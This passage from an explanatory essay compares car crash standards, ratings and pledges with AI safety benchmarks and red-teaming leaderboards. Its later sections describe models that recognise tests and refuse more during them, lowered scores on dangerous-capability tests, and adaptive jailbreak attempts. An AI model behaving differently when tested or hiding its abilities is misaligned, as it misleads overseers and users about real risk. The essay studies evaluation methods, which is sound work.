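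The early ratings did improve cars in other ways. Kahane estimates that carmakers had modified 97 percent of 1986 cars to protect belted occupants in NHTSA's crash test, up from none in 1981. Carmakers presumably made these changes first because they were cheaper than air bags and because the test dummies already wore belts. Since carmakers could improve their scores without air bags, the ratings couldn't make them install air bags.

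The rule also spread early air bags that inflated hard enough to kill some children and people sitting too close. After NHTSA allowed a less demanding certification test, carmakers put gentler bags in 80 percent of 1998 cars and 98 percent of 1999 cars. In low-to-moderate speed crashes, the redesigned bags reduced deaths among infants and children by 83 percent compared with the old ones, and they protected belted drivers just as well. A change in federal rules can evidently alter what carmakers build within a year or two when it makes compliance easier.

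### Side protection

IIHS introduced its side test a year before NHTSA proposed its tougher rule, but an earlier federal rule, phased in from 1994 to 1997, had already required a side crash test. Kahane reports that carmakers at first met that earlier rule with stronger structures and padding, which cut the risk of death in collisions with other vehicles by 33 percent for people on the struck side of two-door cars and by 17 percent for those in four-door cars. NHTSA added a side crash to its ratings for 1997 models.

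A third of 2003 cars already had some kind of side air bag, but only 13 percent had both a curtain for the head and a bag for the chest. IIHS intended its side test, which used a tall barrier, to encourage more side air bags. By 2007, before NHTSA finished its rule, 70 percent of new cars had a side air bag and 49 percent had both kinds.

The final rule set limits on chest and head injuries. It did not explicitly require air bags, but carmakers used them to meet the limits. Schumacher and colleagues noted that by 2012, three years before the rule's final deadline, about 90 percent of rated vehicles had a good rating in the IIHS side test.

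The rule may have mattered more for light trucks, a category that includes SUVs, pickups and vans. The share of new light trucks with both kinds of air bag rose from 23 percent in 2007 to 83 percent in 2012. Manufacturers had been slower to add the air bags to light trucks than to cars, though both faced the same IIHS test for most of those years.

### Electronic stability control

Cars earn no credit in crash tests for systems that prevent crashes, so IIHS promoted stability control through research and safety awards. One NHTSA evaluation, summarized by Kahane, found that stability control reduced involvement in fatal crashes by 23 percent for cars and 20 percent for light trucks.

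NHTSA finished its rule seven months after proposing it. Manufacturers were already adding stability control to light trucks quickly, perhaps because rollovers had given SUVs a bad reputation, and 82 percent of new light trucks had it in 2009. Adoption in cars was much slower, reaching 20 percent of new cars in 2007 and 36 percent in 2009. In the second year of the phase-in, that share doubled to 75 percent, and it reached 100 percent in 2012.

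That jump is the clearest sign of a mandate's effect in the five histories. Stability control had been on sale in the United States since the late 1990s, but carmakers had left it off most of their cars. Chase and Consumer Reports complained about the same practice with later technology.

### Roof strength

In 2009, IIHS introduced a roof-strength rating and NHTSA issued a stronger roof standard. IIHS pressed a metal plate against the roof until the roof crushed by five inches, then compared the force with the vehicle's weight. A good rating required a strength-to-weight ratio of at least 4, so the roof of a 4,000-pound car had to withstand 16,000 pounds. NHTSA had proposed its standard in 2005, and it covered all new vehicles by 2016.

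Schumacher and colleagues credit the IIHS rating with stronger roofs because a roof that only met the legal minimum would earn a low "marginal" grade, two below good, yet virtually all vehicles were rated good by 2022. But they also write that IIHS dropped the test partly because the updated federal requirements were similar to those for a good rating. These two descriptions of the federal standard are hard to reconcile, and how much credit the rating deserves depends on which is right.

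Kahane's tables cover only the 1970s roof standard, so they don't show how many cars met the new one before it took effect. If the law is weaker than the dropped rating, a carmaker that wanted to save weight could now build a weaker roof without losing a grade. Strong roofs probably won't disappear soon, because carmakers keep the same structure for years, but a rating stops protecting an improvement once the testing ends.

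### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver hasn't reacted. It spread through a third instrument, a voluntary pledge that twenty carmakers made in 2016. According to Consumer Reports' *Two more automakers cross finish line*, each company pledged to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of its light-duty vehicles (those up to 8,500 pounds) by the production year starting in September 2022.

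NHTSA and IIHS negotiated the pledge, and their ratings provided its technical requirements. According to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, a carmaker had to attest that its system would earn at least an "advanced" rating in IIHS's track tests and that its warnings met part of NHTSA's rating requirements. Without these requirements, a company could have fulfilled the pledge with a system that hardly worked.

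Automakers adopted AEB at uneven rates. NHTSA announced in the first progress report that only four had made it standard on more than half of their 2017 vehicles. A year later, Tesla, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz were at 93 percent or higher, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. Chase called voluntary agreements ineffective in her testimony to Congress, pointing out that General Motors had reached only 29 percent by August 2019 and Fiat Chrysler 9.5 percent, although the two companies accounted for nearly a third of the American market.

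The slow companies then caught up. Hyundai had gone from 18 to 78 percent in one year, according to IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target*. Claims Journal's *Fifteen Automakers Reach Automatic Braking Goals this Year* (2022) lists the stragglers as Kia at 94 percent, Jaguar Land Rover and Porsche at about three-quarters, and Maserati at 71 percent. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* reports that all twenty met the target by 2023. Chase was right that nobody could compel them but wrong about the outcome, though by then the companies knew a rule was coming because Congress had ordered NHTSA in November 2021 to write one.

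European law, by contrast, began requiring AEB in 2022, along with lane-keeping technology, drowsiness detection and speed warnings, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023). The American pledge produced about the same result for basic AEB at about the same time, but American carmakers had made no such promise about the other features.

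NHTSA proposed its own automatic emergency braking rule in June 2023 and published the final version in May 2024, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The agency expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. NHTSA had first proposed giving carmakers about three years to comply, but the final rule gave most of them until September 2029. Small manufacturers got an extra year, according to Claims Journal's *US to Require New Cars to Have Emergency Braking Systems by 2029* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reported that Harkey, the IIHS president, welcomed the rule but called the long delay unnecessary.

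The rule is far more demanding than the pledge. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight. IIHS had asked for the night requirement after finding that existing systems often failed to detect them at night. High speeds are difficult because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs about 26 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 158 feet from 62 mph, so the system has to recognize the danger six times as far away. A false alarm also makes the car brake hard on a fast road.

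Carmakers called the requirement "practically impossible with available technology" and sued in January 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025). The new Trump administration promptly postponed the rule's effective date so it could review the rule. By September, NHTSA was planning to give carmakers two more years, according to Claims Journal. The lawsuit is on hold. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the government told the court in March 2026 that it was still preparing the change.

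On 24 November 2026, fourteen months after announcing the plan, NHTSA published a proposal to give most makers until September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency has taken public comments and made the change final, although its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes the change as an extension.

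NHTSA's main evidence for the delay came from its own rating program, even though ratings are supposed to help a regulator decide when to raise the minimum. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said AEB was standard on almost all light vehicles but that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected." In its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency feared that carmakers would be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles.

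Carmakers had improved quickly when IIHS toughened its own automatic emergency braking test, but IIHS tests at lower speeds than the rule's maximum, so both findings can be true. Chase's coalition called the proposal to delay the rule "an unnecessary delay that further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the coalition found it especially odd that the same department was speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

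### Order and delay

The order of mandates and ratings varied. NHTSA proposed automatic protection before it had a rating program, while IIHS rated side protection before NHTSA proposed upgrading its old rule. Most of the AEB hardware was in place before the AEB rule existed. Rules that followed a rating or a pledge differed from it in strictness. The roof rule was apparently weaker than the rating, and the AEB rule is much tougher than the pledge.

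Much of the wait comes after the agency finishes a rule. NHTSA took 7 months to turn its stability-control proposal into a final rule, 11 months for AEB and 40 months for side protection. It then gave carmakers more than four years to finish fitting stability control and about seven to meet the side-protection rule in every vehicle. Some of that time is unavoidable, because carmakers design a new model years before they sell it. Ratings have no compliance date, so a company can respond whenever it next redesigns a car, but it faces the same engineering schedule.

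Extending the earlier trend gives a crude estimate of what each rule added. The table below projects Kahane's figures in a straight line to 2012, using their average yearly increase from 2003 to 2007.

| Share of new vehicles | 2003 | 2007 | 2012 at the same pace | Actual 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and chest side air bags, cars | 13% | 49% | 95% | 91% |
| Head and chest side air bags, light trucks | 2% | 23% | 50% | 83% |
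| Stability control, cars | 12% | 20% | 31% | 100% |
| Stability control, light trucks | 8% | 49% | 100% | 100% |

On these assumptions, the final rules had little effect on side air bags in cars or stability control in light trucks, which were on course to become nearly universal anyway. The rules had a large effect on stability control in cars. A binding rule seems to make the most difference when carmakers have put a proven technology in only some of their vehicles.

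The straight-line projection could easily be wrong. It may be too low, because new technology often spreads slowly at first and then speeds up as it gets cheaper, so stability control in cars might have passed 31 percent by a wide margin. It may also be too high, because NHTSA proposed its side-impact rule in 2004 and some of the growth before 2007 may have come from carmakers preparing for it. A proper test would need similar carmakers that faced only the rating or only the rule, but nearly all carmakers in the United States faced both.

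Whether a mandate or a rating brings a safety feature to new cars, the feature spreads much more slowly among all cars in use. Only 20 percent of cars in use had stability control in 2012. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, estimated that a feature introduced on luxury cars typically takes 30 years to become available on 95 percent of vehicles in use. It expected frontal air bags to reach that level in 2016, according to Automotive Fleet's *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years* (2012). An AI developer that replaces an online model for every user at once avoids this delay.

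### Features with and without a mandate

HLDI came closer to having a comparison group in 2019, when it studied seven features in vehicles on American roads. Rear cameras had become mandatory, and AEB was covered by the carmakers' pledge. The other five were rear parking sensors, blind-spot monitoring, forward collision warning, lane-departure warning and headlights that turn with the steering.

Six of the seven safety features were spreading faster than before, but IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) reports that cameras and automatic emergency braking (AEB) sped up further after the camera mandate and the AEB pledge were announced. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) expected AEB to go from about 5 percent of registered vehicles in 2018 to 24 percent in 2023, and cameras to pass 50 percent. It expected turning headlights to gain only one percentage point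 a year and reach 10 percent, even though insurance data showed that they reduced claims.

This is reasonable evidence that a deadline helps. But regulators and carmakers tend to pick features that work well and cost little, and those would probably spread faster than adaptive headlights even without a deadline. IIHS also helped negotiate the AEB pledge, so its affiliate was partly judging IIHS's own work.

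The pledge itself offers a better comparison, because it gave vehicles of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds until the production year starting in September 2025. In 2022, when most makers had nearly finished fitting AEB to their lighter vehicles, Ford had fitted it to 76 percent of these heavier ones and Stellantis to 34 percent, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*. Mercedes-Benz had fitted it to none, despite being among the first to fit it to lighter vehicles. These companies already knew how to build the technology, but mostly waited until the deadline was closer. The deadline probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since heavy pickups and vans may be harder to equip and businesses buy many of them. But the gap suggests that the pledge's deadline mattered, even without a penalty for missing it.

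HLDI also found that ratings were improving vehicles faster than before. The share of tested vehicles with a good rating had risen by an average of 2 percentage points a year in the oldest IIHS frontal test and 6 points a year in the newer small overlap test. HLDI's senior vice president, Matt Moore, thought ratings had become a more important marketing tool. But the two tests measure different things, and carmakers had learned a lot about crash structures by the time the newer one was introduced.

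A rating can also have uneven effects on different kinds of vehicle. NHTSA began rating rollover resistance for 2001 models, based mainly on the static stability factor:

static stability factor = (track width ÷ 2) ÷ height of the center of gravity

A wide, low vehicle scores higher and is harder to tip over. An SUV with wheels 60 inches apart and a center of gravity 26 inches high scores 1.15, and lowering the center of gravity by an inch raises that to 1.20. No federal standard set a minimum score. Kahane summarizes a study which found that SUVs improved substantially, especially after the 2000 model year, while pickups hardly changed. The rating may have caused the improvement in SUVs, but some SUV makers were already moving to more car-like designs, so buyers' tastes may explain part of the difference between SUVs and pickups.

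A feature can spread without a mandate or a rating if drivers like it. Almost all new cars have rear-window defoggers, which federal standards don't require, because drivers find them convenient. NHTSA found no statistically significant reduction in crashes from them. Antilock brakes reduce nonfatal crashes but have almost no net effect on fatal ones. Researchers therefore still have to find out whether a quickly adopted feature saves lives.

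### Ratings in countries with weak rules

Latin America gives a rough idea of what ratings can do where legal requirements are weaker. Latin NCAP, the region's crash-rating program, published its first results in 2010. At that time, carmakers there still sold many small cars without air bags, which was no longer legal in the United States.

Some companies responded quickly to bad publicity. In 2017 the Chevrolet Onix, Brazil's best-selling car, received zero stars because it protected adults so poorly in a side crash. General Motors strengthened it, and the improved version earned three stars within about a year. General Motors wanted to keep selling the Onix for years, so fixing it made commercial sense.

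The Nissan Tsuru, a cheap Mexican car based on a design from the early 1990s, received zero stars in 2013. In this case, by contrast, Nissan kept making the car until 2017, by which time Mexico had adopted new safety requirements that it would not have met. Redesigning it would have been expensive, and people bought it because it was cheap. Like maker A in the earlier example, Nissan could accept the bad score and keep its customers.

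Brazil had a similar problem with the Volkswagen Kombi, a van dating from the 1950s. From 2014 the law required frontal air bags and antilock brakes in all new cars. Volkswagen couldn't practically add them to the Kombi, so it stopped making the van at the end of 2013. The law ended production on a fixed date, whereas the Tsuru stayed on sale for about four years after its rating.

Even these cases don't isolate the effect of ratings. Latin American governments were tightening their rules in the same decade, as India did after Global NCAP's first tests there, and carmakers could see that more rules were coming. Many of the companies had already developed safer structures and air bags for Europe and the United States, where laws required them. General Motors could improve the Onix with methods its engineers knew from other markets, so standards elsewhere helped make ratings in Latin America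 effective.

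## Whether test scores predict real harm

Minimum standards and public ratings both depend on tests. If a test predicts harm poorly, a standard based on it will keep some safe products off the market and allow some dangerous ones, and a rating based on it will lead buyers to choose less safe products.

A test is reliable if it gives the same product about the same score every time. It is valid if products with better scores do less harm in real use. A reliable test can still be invalid. An inspector who counted a car's cup holders would get the same number every time, but the count wouldn't predict how well the car protects people in a crash.

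### Crashing the same car twice

In its 1995 review, GAO found that the average chance of a serious injury in NHTSA's car rating test fell from over 50 percent in 1980 to under 20 percent in 1993, partly because of air bags. The differences between cars also shrank. GAO thought it reasonable to believe that carmakers' efforts to score well had made people safer on the road, but it couldn't say by how much.

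Any one model's score was less trustworthy, because NHTSA usually crashed only one car of each model. For a 1984 study, the agency tested 12 Chevrolet Citations built one after another, and their head injury readings varied widely.

GAO also compared NHTSA's tests with essentially the same tests that carmakers had run on some of their own cars, treating each company's test as a repeat of NHTSA's. Only about half of the pairs would have earned the same number of stars. The rating differed by one star in 32 percent of pairs and by two or more in 8 percent, which implies that 60 percent matched, so "about half" is a loose description. A car that earned four stars in its first test could have earned anything from two to five in its second.

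NHTSA's formulas show how easily this can happen. The car in the earlier example, with a head injury score of 500 and a chest reading of 40 g, had a 9 percent risk of serious injury and earned five stars. If a second crash test gave a head injury score of 700 and the same chest reading, the risk would be 13 percent and the car would get four stars. Averaging four crash tests would halve the random error, but NHTSA would have to buy and crash four times as many cars.

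Variation between repeated tests affects a minimum standard less when most products are far from the limit. GAO noted that readings in the legally required test tended to cluster well below the legal ceilings, so a second crash would probably have turned few passes into failures. A star rating has four boundaries instead of one, and many more cars are close to one of them.

### Crash scores and road deaths

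Differences in death rates between car models mostly reflect who drives them. Fast cars that appeal to young men are in many fatal crashes because of how their owners drive, even if the cars protect people as well as any other.

Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both cars are then in essentially the same crash, and it hardly matters which driver was careless beforehand. He found 396 such collisions in which both drivers wore belts, at least one driver died, and NHTSA had tested both models or closely related ones.

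The cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes still affected who survived. Suppose 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars collide with 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars. Kahane's formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women. He therefore compared the actual deaths in each group of cars with the number he would expect from weight, age and sex alone:

reduction in risk = 1 − (actual deaths in better cars ÷ actual deaths in worse cars) ÷ (expected deaths in better cars ÷ expected deaths in worse cars)

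In 125 of the collisions, one car had a chest reading above 56 g in NHTSA's test and the other did not. Eighty drivers died in the cars with the worse readings, compared with an expected 68.2. In the cars with the better readings, 74 died, compared with an expected 77.6. After adjusting for the higher expected risk of drivers in the better-scoring cars, their risk of death was 19 percent lower than that of the other drivers.

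Kahane divided the cars in several other ways and got similar results.

| Better car | Worse car | Collisions | Reduction in risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest reading up to 56 g | Above 56 g | 125 | 19% |
| Head injury score below 1,000 | Above 1,200 | 113 | 14% |
| Low force on the thighbones | High force | 132 | 20% |
| Good combined score | Poor combined score | 117 | 26% |

He chose the weights in the combined score to best fit these same collisions, so the 26 percent figure is probably a little high. The cutoffs that best separated safer cars from deadlier ones were close to the limits already in the federal standard. This is unusually good support for a legal limit, because regulators had set the limits from injury research before anyone could compare them with deaths in these cars.

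The thighbone result is odd because a broken leg rarely kills anyone. Kahane couldn't fully explain it, but he pointed out that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement. A reading can therefore predict deaths without measuring what causes them. But a carmaker could pad the area around the knees to improve the thighbone reading without making the car less deadly.

A year later, GAO compared predicted injury risk with death rates among belted drivers in frontal crashes, using registration counts for each model and the federal census of fatal crashes. It sorted the cars into fifths by their test results, with average predicted risks of 9, 14, 19, 31 and 72 percent from best to worst. The worst fifth had a significantly higher death rate than the others, but GAO found no significant difference among the other four.

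Some real differences may have been too small to detect. But Kahane also mostly compared roughly the worst fifth of cars with better ones, so both studies indicate that the test was good at identifying bad cars and much less good at ranking the rest. That is enough for a minimum standard, but a five-star scale also has to rank the rest accurately.

The evidence for Europe's ratings looks stronger. The European Commission's *Safety Ratings* (2018) reports that people in cars with five Euro NCAP stars have a 68 percent lower risk of fatal injury than people in two-star cars, and a 23 percent lower risk of serious injury. The comparison spans three stars, so a buyer can't learn much from it about choosing between four stars and five. Two-star ratings were normal when Euro NCAP began in the late 1990s, so many of the five-star cars were presumably also newer, with improvements that the crash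 tests don't measure.

The European Commission also describes car safety ratings based on real crashes. The Swedish insurer Folksam publishes such ratings. They cover every kind of crash and every seat, but analysts have to separate the car's effect from the driver's, and they can't rate a car model until it has been in enough crashes. These ratings are most useful as a check on laboratory ratings.

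### Cars built for the test

A test can also become less valid as makers learn what it measures. In 2012, IIHS began crashing cars into a barrier at the driver's front corner. Some carmakers strengthened mainly that side, and IIHS found that cars with good ratings could protect the front passenger much less well than the driver. In 2017 it began testing the passenger's side too. The gap may not have caused many deaths, since Schumacher and colleagues estimate that a good passenger's-side rating reduces a belted person's risk of death by only 3 percent. But it showed that some carmakers were improving mainly what was tested, and IIHS could correct this only because it was willing to test the other side.

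In NHTSA's 35 mph frontal test, drivers' head injury readings in small and midsize cars fell by about 40 percent between the models of around 1980 and those of around 1990, but the improvements since then have not been statistically significant. Some crash researchers think carmakers now tune belts and air bags to earn stars in a crash that few people ever have. They estimate that crashes that severe account for only about 9 percent of severe injuries to belted people. Tuning a car for such a crash could even make it worse in the milder ones that cause most of the injuries.

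They are right that a single crash is a narrow sample of what happens on the road. GAO had pointed out that all frontal collisions together account for only slightly more than half of injury-producing accidents. Their evidence that cars have stopped getting safer is weaker. They found that 1.66 percent of belted drivers in frontal crashes were seriously injured in cars built before 1990, compared with 1.39 percent in cars built since 2010. These figures are uncertain enough that the true risk could have stayed the same or fallen by half. Kahane found that belted drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 20 to 25 percent between 1979 and 1991 models, with the largest decreases soon after 1982. This fits the idea that carmakers made the easy improvements first.

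### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate's official test has 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each of its twelve hazards. Some imitate a naive user who simply asks for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

A group of other AI models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share of the judgments. Ghosh and colleagues keep the judges secret because a developer could otherwise use them to filter its model's answers and get a perfect score even if the model wasn't perfectly safe.

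The grade depends on two numbers:

violation rate = answers that break the rules ÷ all answers

relative rate = the model's violation rate ÷ the reference violation rate

The reference is the worse of the rates for the two best-scoring small, fairly open models.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very good | Relative rate of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Relative rate between 0.5 and 1.5 |
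| Fair | Relative rate from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Relative rate of 3 or more |

Suppose the reference rate is 2 percent, or 240 bad answers out of 12,000. A model with 120 bad answers would be "very good", one with 300 would be "good" and one with 720 would be "poor". Unlike crash-test stars, these grades don't correspond to an estimated chance of injury. If the reference models improved, a chatbot that hadn't changed could get a lower grade.

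Ghosh and colleagues consider the AI judges' mistakes the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the judges to let few bad answers through, so the judges wrongly flag many acceptable ones. The margin of error in a model's score can span several grades. But the judges make the same kind of mistake on the reference models, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this cancels much of the problem.

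Comparing a model with a reference model may not cancel all of the judges' error. Suppose the judges miss 10 percent of bad answers and flag 1 percent of acceptable ones. A model that breaks the rules 0.5 percent of the time would then have a measured rate of 1.45 percent, and a reference model with a true rate of 2 percent would have a measured rate of 2.78 percent. The model's true relative rate is 0.25, but its measured relative rate is 0.52, so it would be rated "good" instead of "very good". A flawless model would have a measured rate of 1 percent and could never be rated "excellent".

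The benchmark also grades only one answer at a time, so it can't detect a chatbot that gradually encourages a vulnerable person over a long conversation. It doesn't test for bias either. On medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, the judges check whether the answer includes a suitable disclaimer, not whether it is true, so a chatbot could pass after recommending a dangerous dose of a drug if it also told the user to consult a doctor.

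The benchmark doesn't imitate expert attackers either. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted an attack to a particular model would produce a "substantially higher unsafe rate". In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval automatically adjusted its prompts based on a model's responses, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds. Attacks that worked on one system often worked less well on others, so any fixed list of attacks may favor some models. A follow-up benchmark does use deliberate attacks, but in the draft version MLCommons tests mainly open-weight models (which anyone can download). It doesn't name the models in its results, so buyers can't use them to choose one.

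The overall grade also counts every bad answer equally. A model that gave 50 bad answers to the 1,000 prompts about weapons of mass destruction and none to the other 11,000 would have the same violation rate, 0.42 percent, as a model whose 50 bad answers were all about defamation. Only the separate grades for each hazard would show the difference.

Ghosh and colleagues write that their list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". They define a hazard as a possible source of harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. AILuminate measures hazards in this sense. It can still be useful, just as a brake test is useful without crash data, but its grades don't show that a "very good" chatbot injures fewer people than a "good" one.

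### Small changes in wording

Stanovsky and colleagues base their claim that benchmarks can't support regulation on an experiment similar to the one with the 12 Citations. They took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a collection based on government rules and company policies, and produced 20 versions of each, changing details such as capital letters, punctuation and the sentence introducing the task, but not the request itself. They gave all the versions to 11 models, and another AI model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal.

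For most of the models, the safety scores from the best and worst wordings differed by at least 5 percentage points, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20.

Chance could explain the smaller differences, because chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose 16 of the 160 requests are borderline, and a model refuses each of them half the time at random, whatever the wording. Over 20 runs, its highest and lowest scores would typically differ by almost 5 points. Chance is less likely to explain the 20-point range, since even a model that randomly refused each of the 160 requests half the time would typically have a range of about 15 points. The wording clearly had some effect, since Stanovsky and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between 24 percent of the pairs of wordings they compared for a typical model, about five times as many as chance alone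 should produce.

Random error of this kind is easier to reduce for AI than for cars, because asking a model the same question in different words costs almost nothing. If the score for a single wording is typically 4 points away from a model's average, the average of 20 independent wordings will typically be off by only 0.9 points. A legal test could require many wordings and apply its limit to the average score.

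An average score may be the wrong measure because it describes the experience of an ordinary user, who asks once. An attacker can keep trying until something works. If a model refuses 95 percent of the versions of a request, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64 percent chance of getting an answer. For deliberate misuse, the effort needed to find a wording that works probably predicts harm better than the average score.

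FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, measures something close to that cost. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July 2026 comparison of four frontier models under identical conditions. Testers looked for reusable attacks that would reliably get a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the models failed at low cost, and the other two withstood the attacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the difference in cost at more than a hundredfold. For the two models that withstood the attacks, the cost is only a lower bound, because it depends on how long the testers searched. The testers also used a basic set of attacks, and a more skilled attacker might have done better.

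These results are more relevant to current policy than those of Stanovsky and colleagues, who tested models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, well behind the frontier. These results still don't show how much formatting alone would change a frontier model's score, but a hundredfold gap is far too large for formatting to explain. Like crash tests, AI safety tests may be able to identify the worst products long before they can rank the good ones.

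### Choosing how to score

Two testers can get the same answers from a model and still disagree about how safe it is. Some raters also test whether models answer harmless questions, so that a chatbot can't score well by refusing everything. They then have to decide how many unnecessary refusals count as much as one dangerous answer.

Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart. It reports separate scores for risk and unnecessary refusals, but ranks models by risk alone. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that published *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched a safety index on 1 December that draws on Fortress and four other evaluations. The index combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into a single score, with more weight on the refusals.

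The choice of weights can decide which model wins. In this invented example, model A is more cautious and model B more helpful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 90% |
| Harmless requests answered | 70% | 95% |
| Score with equal weights | 84 | 92.5 |
| Score with refusals counting four times as much | 92.4 | 91 |

Either weighting can be reasonable, since a school might prefer model A and a hospital laboratory might prefer model B. A published rating can include both numbers so that buyers can decide for themselves, but a regulator setting a minimum has to choose one weighting for everyone.

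Raters also have to decide whether to test a model with the separate filters that can block dangerous requests. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without them to imitate a motivated attacker, who could leave them out. Ghosh and colleagues advise people who use open-weight models to run the whole system, including the filters. Testing without filters suits a rating of misuse, while testing with them suits a rating of what an ordinary customer would experience. The same model could do badly without filters and well with them.

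Artificial Analysis starts with harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because the answer depends heavily on context. This should make the scores easier to defend, but a high score isn't evidence that a model won't manipulate people.

Scoring rules can have an even larger effect on tests of a model's capabilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. A law requiring stronger safeguards for models with horizons above 24 hours would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol under one rule and cover it under the other two.

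Crash tests avoid most of this trouble because regulators fix the procedure in advance, down to the dummy and the formula for the head injury score. An AI standard would also need a procedure fixed before developers knew their results, or each developer would argue for the rule that suited its model.

### Models that recognize a test

Some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Crash tests don't normally have this problem, because a car can't tell a test barrier from a wall.

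Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests when it detects a test and 90 percent when it doesn't. If it detects 80 percent of the test prompts, it will refuse 97.2 percent of all the test prompts. In real use, where it detects no tests, it will give harmful answers to 10 percent of harmful requests, more than three times the 2.8 percent rate on the test. Running the test again wouldn't help, because the model would detect the same share of prompts and get the same score.

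The problem is just as serious for tests of dangerous abilities. A model that scored lower when it detected a test would appear to be safely below a threshold. The developer might then release it without the safeguards required above that threshold.

Volkswagen equipped millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without its developer intending it.

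Testers can make their prompts look more like ordinary use, although a capable model may still detect the difference. A more direct check would be to compare a model's answers in tests with its answers to similar requests from real users. Only the developer has the records to do this for a proprietary model.

### No census of AI harm

Car researchers can check each step between a crash test and a death. Dummy readings predict injuries, and records of real crashes show whether fewer people die in crashes involving cars with better readings. AI testers have begun to develop the first part of a similar series of checks. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes how the British government's testers did this.

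The AI Security Institute started with automated questions, which are quick to run and can cover many dangers. If the results were worrying, experts probed the model by hand. The most demanding method was to compare how well people did a task using the model and using existing tools such as internet search. The automated questions didn't resemble real use, so the institute intended them mainly to indicate what the slower methods would find. It was still unclear how far the automated questions could replace those methods.

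Even the most expensive tests use substitutes for the real danger, because nobody can ask volunteers to build a working weapon. The AI Security Institute therefore wanted experts to confirm that each substitute matched a realistic path to harm. At the time, it considered the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify that a system was safe. Testing has improved, but there is still no established link between test results and actual harm.

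Kahane and GAO could examine that link because the federal census covers every fatal crash in the United States, including the vehicles involved, the people in them and whether they wore seat belts. Registration records provided the number of cars of each model on the road. There are no comparable counts of harms or use for AI. The International AI Safety Report estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and it describes a growing number of deepfake incidents and criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. This is good evidence that AI contributes to real harm, but a worldwide total of users and a list of incidents aren't enough to determine whether models with better safety scores cause less of it.

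The missing numbers matter because a safety score measures only one part of the expected harm:

expected harm = dangerous requests × share the model answers × chance that an answer leads to harm × damage done

AILuminate estimates something close to the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. Suppose one model answers 1 percent of dangerous requests and receives a million of them, while another answers 2 percent and receives 100,000. The first has the better score but gives 10,000 dangerous answers, compared with 2,000 from the second. Some answers also add no danger, because the person could have found the same information in a library, while others may save an attacker months of work.

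Counting harms by model would also raise the problem Kahane had with fast cars and young men. A model might be involved in many crimes because it has weak safeguards, because criminals have heard that it does, or because many people use it. Kahane solved his problem by comparing two cars in the same crash. The closest equivalent for AI would be comparing how two models respond to the same dangerous request from the same person. Attackers may well try a request on more than one model, but each developer sees only the conversations with its own.

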